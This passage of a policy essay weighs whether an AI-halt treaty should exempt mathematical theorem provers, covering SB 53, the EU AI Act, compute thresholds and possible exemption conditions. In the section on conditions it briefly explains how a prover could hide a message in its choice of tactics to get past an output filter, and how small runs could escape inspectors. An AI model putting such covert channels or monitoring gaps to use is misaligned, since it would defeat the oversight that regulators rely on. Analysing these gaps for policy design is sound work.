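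*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit particular AI abilities and uses. Its targets include systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose capabilities nobody can bound in advance. AlphaProof seems unlikely to fall under the last two bans, since it can only propose tactics and Lean discards the ones that fail. The ban on AI improving AI is harder to apply. Gemini wrote most of AlphaProof's training problems, so a broad reading would cover AlphaProof's own training. A prover could also fall under the ban later if somebody used it to prove a theorem that led to a faster training algorithm.

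In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation to slow it down instead. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Capability thresholds would block these companies from training or deploying models without matching gains in safety and security. The rules would probably not cover a start-up that trains only provers, but they would cover Anthropic even if a model's next stage of training consisted entirely of Lean proofs.

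Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during that time. This rule restricts what the model is used for. A mathematician could use it for number theory from the first day, but not to prove that a new training algorithm converges faster. Some theorems would be hard to classify, because a faster way to multiply matrices is a respectable result in pure mathematics and would also make AI training cheaper.

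Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that even the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use. Researchers could presumably also keep using older specialist provers during the wait.

### California and the European Union

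Two existing laws contain more precise definitions than the halt proposals, though neither imposes a halt. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which had been law for about a year when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reviewed it. Amodei describes the act as transparency legislation. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't restrict what they train.

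SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, which concern data, purpose and capability respectively. A Lean prover built on a general-purpose model meets the data condition and probably the capability condition. Its developer could plausibly argue that it fails the purpose condition because it wasn't designed for general output. Even for foundation models, the law's main duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, far more than any known prover used.

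The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. AlphaProof probably exceeds that compute threshold, and the Lean code it generates is text. But the guidelines exclude large models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and a prover that outputs only tactics looks like that example. Training a general-purpose model only on mathematics for its last month doesn't by itself make it narrow under this definition.

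SB 53 covers a model only if it is broad in every respect. That makes sense for a law that imposes reporting duties, because missing a model does limited harm. A cautious halt would instead exempt a model only if it is narrow in every respect. Many provers are broad in some respects and narrow in others, so the halt would cover them but SB 53 would not.

### Four systems under five tests

The table shows how the tests apply to two Google DeepMind systems, the larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, and the copy of Qwen3-14B-Base that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The last column shows whether Article VIII would restrict the research behind each system if its methods were new.

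| System | Data | Purpose | Outputs | Capability | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Probably allowed |
| AlphaProof | Mixed | Narrow | Narrow in use | Unknown outside proof | Possibly restricted |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Broad | Narrow | Broad | Probably broad | Possibly restricted |
| Qwen3-14B-Base with mathematics training | Broad | Unclear | Broad | Broad | Probably restricted |

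AlphaGeometry is easy to classify as narrow. Its language model was trained only on generated geometry problems and can output only its own notation. The method for generating those problems would do little for a general-purpose model, because it needs a symbolic engine, which few other fields have.

AlphaProof's data is mixed because the network was trained on a large amount of code before it learned to prove anything. Its outputs are narrow only because the environment discards everything except valid tactics. This filter is in the software around the network, so anyone with a copy of the parameters could run the network without it and test whether it still writes ordinary programs. AlphaProof's purpose is narrow if that means proving theorems, but Silver and Sutton present it as a model for AI that learns from experience in many fields, which also makes its training loop a plausible candidate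 for restriction.

Data, purpose and capability lead to the most sharply conflicting answers for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. DeepSeek built it to write Lean proofs, but started from a model trained on trillions of tokens covering many subjects, and the prover reasons in ordinary language before it writes Lean. Nobody has published tests of how much general ability it kept after the proof training. DeepSeek's purpose is a poor guide here because the company released the parameters, so anyone can download them and fine-tune the prover for uses unrelated to mathematics.

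Whether the Qwen model's training data counts as narrow depends on how far back an inspector looks. The final stage of training used only mathematics, while pretraining used general data. Scher and colleagues require a developer to hand over the data for the run that needs approval. If that run is further training of an older model, the data could be entirely mathematics even though the resulting model is better at programming and science. The same training could be meant to improve the model's mathematics or to make it a better general assistant. A new method for this kind of training would almost certainly count as an improvement to general-purpose AI.

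Some proposed measures of capability would miss the change. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning doesn't affect this number. The Qwen model's pretraining loss was therefore fixed before its reinforcement learning on mathematics began. Direct tests would work better, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

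### The case for an exemption

A user doesn't have to trust a prover, because the kernel checks its work. The case that outputs are safe is therefore stronger for mathematics than for medicine, which the draft treaty already names as a possible carve-out, since a wrong diagnosis can look convincing but the kernel normally rejects a wrong proof. However, the kernel doesn't check the network that wrote the proof, so a system that produces valid proofs could still be dangerous if somebody gave it other tools.

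Provers can also make software safer. Leanstral has found bugs in public code, and a proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, not just the ones tested. An exempt prover could also help enforce the halt. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to stay on site at data centres because current remote monitoring technology probably has security holes that a chip's owner could exploit. Verified monitoring software would have fewer of these holes, although proofs about the code can't prevent tampering with the hardware.

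The most ambitious argument comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they propose that people should run powerful AI only when it comes with a proof that it meets their requirements:

1. People write a formal specification of what the system must and must not do.
2. An AI writes a program, together with a proof that the program meets the specification.
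3. A small, trusted checker verifies the proof, and the program runs only if the proof passes.

Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but checking it doesn't, so people don't have to trust or understand the AI that found it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that for abilities that exist only inside a neural network, AI could be used to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. If this is the way to build safe AI, a halt that stopped progress on provers would delay the research that might allow the halt to end.

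The weak point of the argument is the specification. "This program never writes outside its own memory" is easy to state formally, but "this system never harms anyone" would require a formal model of people and the world, and a prover cannot check whether such a model is right. The argument is therefore strong for operating systems, chip designs and monitoring devices, and much weaker for an AI that gives advice or runs a company.

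Opponents of an exemption can reasonably reply that mathematicians would keep very capable provers without one. The draft treaty allows continued use of existing models in monitored facilities, and the best provers of 2026 are existing general-purpose models. An exemption for new training would give mathematicians only the improvement over those models.

That reply depends on when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues say that once a model could do catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. If mathematicians lost access to the strongest general-purpose models in a late halt, specialist provers would become much more valuable, because they might be the only strong provers anyone could still use freely.

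### The case against an exemption

Methods are harder to contain than models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate, in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. If a prover team published a discovery like that, every legal training run could soon produce a more capable model.

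Supporters can answer that this has rarely happened, and that prover teams adopted GRPO from work on other models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so an exemption limited to small runs would slow the search for new algorithms too.

But the history comes from a time when anyone could do this research on any kind of model. Under a halt with an exemption, mathematics would be one of the few fields where a reinforcement learning expert could legally keep working on large experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. A handful of well-funded mathematics laboratories could hire most of those few hundred.

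Supporters might see this as an advantage. Scher and colleagues cite a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Prover laboratories could do the same for AI researchers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the centre aimed to move scientists away from weapons, while a reinforcement learning expert at a prover laboratory would be doing almost the same work as before.

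Skill transfer is a more limited worry because it applies mainly to provers built on general-purpose models. Training these models on ordinary mathematics problems often makes them better at programming and science too. The best reply is to exempt only provers trained from scratch. That would exclude most of the strongest provers, so an exemption safe enough to satisfy critics might be of little use to mathematicians.

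The treaty's compute limits already partly cover distillation. Someone could train a general-purpose model on an exempt prover's proofs, but that model would still have to stay within the limits. The exemption would only give it better data. Nobody has published a comparison of general-purpose models trained with and without a specialist's proofs, so it is unknown how much better the data would be.

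Provers could also contribute directly to AI research, by proving that an algorithm gives the same results as one that uses more compute or by verifying the design of a faster chip. TTT-Discover's record-breaking graphics-processor program shows that training on a single technical problem can already speed up AI hardware. A rule about training can't prevent this use, because the training may be finished before anyone chooses the problem. An exemption would need a separate rule on use, like the one in Anthropic's waiting period, and somebody would have to enforce it for each theorem.

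The objection about methods seems the hardest to overcome. An inspector can test a prover and restrict access to its parameters, but a new training rule may be short enough to describe in a paragraph, which would make it hard to control.

### Conditions on an exemption

A treaty could exempt mathematics training on certain conditions, and inspectors would already have some of the tools to check them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body could inspect the code and data of a monitored run, obtain copies of the model during training, and test the finished model.

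**No general-purpose base model.** This condition would exclude DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the Qwen model, and with them most of the risk of skill transfer. It would not settle the case of AlphaProof, whose network started from scratch but was trained on code full of English comments. A developer could bring general knowledge back in through the training data, by having a large model write millions of "mathematics problems" about chemistry or company finances. Inspectors would therefore have to read samples of the data as well as check where the parameters came from. The condition would also make provers much weaker, because they improve a great deal when they can reason in ordinary language first.

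**Outputs limited to Lean.** A filter could release only files that Lean accepts. It would stop people from using an exempt prover as a chatbot, but Lean is a full programming language, and it accepts this file:

```
/- Any English text can go in a comment. -/
def reply : String := "It can also go in a string."
```

A stricter filter could remove comments and release only proofs of theorems that the user submitted, but a proof can still carry a hidden message. If either of two tactics would work at each of 1,000 points in a long proof, the choices could encode 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. That is a small amount of information, and a standard program could remove much of it by rewriting each proof in a uniform style. The larger problem is that someone who steals the model's parameters can run it without the filter.

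**Tests outside mathematics.** Inspectors could give the prover questions on law, biology and programming before and after its training. This would detect the kind of improvement that Huan and colleagues measured. The main danger is that the prover scores low because of the format rather than ignorance, as Qwen3-14B did when its long reasoning was switched on. Multiple-choice questions make guessing easy to recognize. On 1,000 questions with four options, blind guessing gets about 250 right, with a standard deviation of about 14. A score of 300 would therefore be good evidence of knowledge, while a score of 20 would mostly show that the prover can't follow the instructions.

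If a prover can't answer in the test's format, inspectors could fine-tune a copy on a few thousand ordinary questions and answers, then do the same to an untrained network of the same size. If the prover learned much faster and did better on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover, it probably had general knowledge or skill that the first test missed. This would take more work than a normal benchmark, and it still wouldn't detect a new method that becomes dangerous only in a different model.

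**No distillation.** A ban on training general-purpose models on an exempt prover's proofs would protect against copying files, and inspectors could search the data from monitored runs for known proofs. Runs below 10²² FLOP would escape this check, but a run of that size could train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens, enough for 35 million proofs of the length that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes. Mathematicians also want to publish their proofs and add them to Mathlib, where anyone can download them. If the ban also applied in the other direction, provers could not learn from a general-purpose model's output, and AlphaProof would have lost most of its 80 million practice statements.

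**Allowing only approved algorithms** is the one condition aimed at methods. If it applied to every exempt run, it would stop a laboratory from developing a new learning rule at scale under cover of mathematics. Inspectors would have to decide how different a method must be to count as new. For example, Dr. GRPO differs from GRPO partly by leaving out one division, which changes about one line of code but also changes how much a model learns from each question. Scher and colleagues let the technical body approve a set of small modifications before a run begins, which would help with routine adjustments. A determined team could still test ideas in runs too small to need approval, where the research ban would apply but no inspector would be watching.

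If an approved method turned out to be dangerous, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on research, for up to 30 days before the Executive Council had to agree. That would stop new work quickly, but it would not recall papers a laboratory had already published or models it had already trained.
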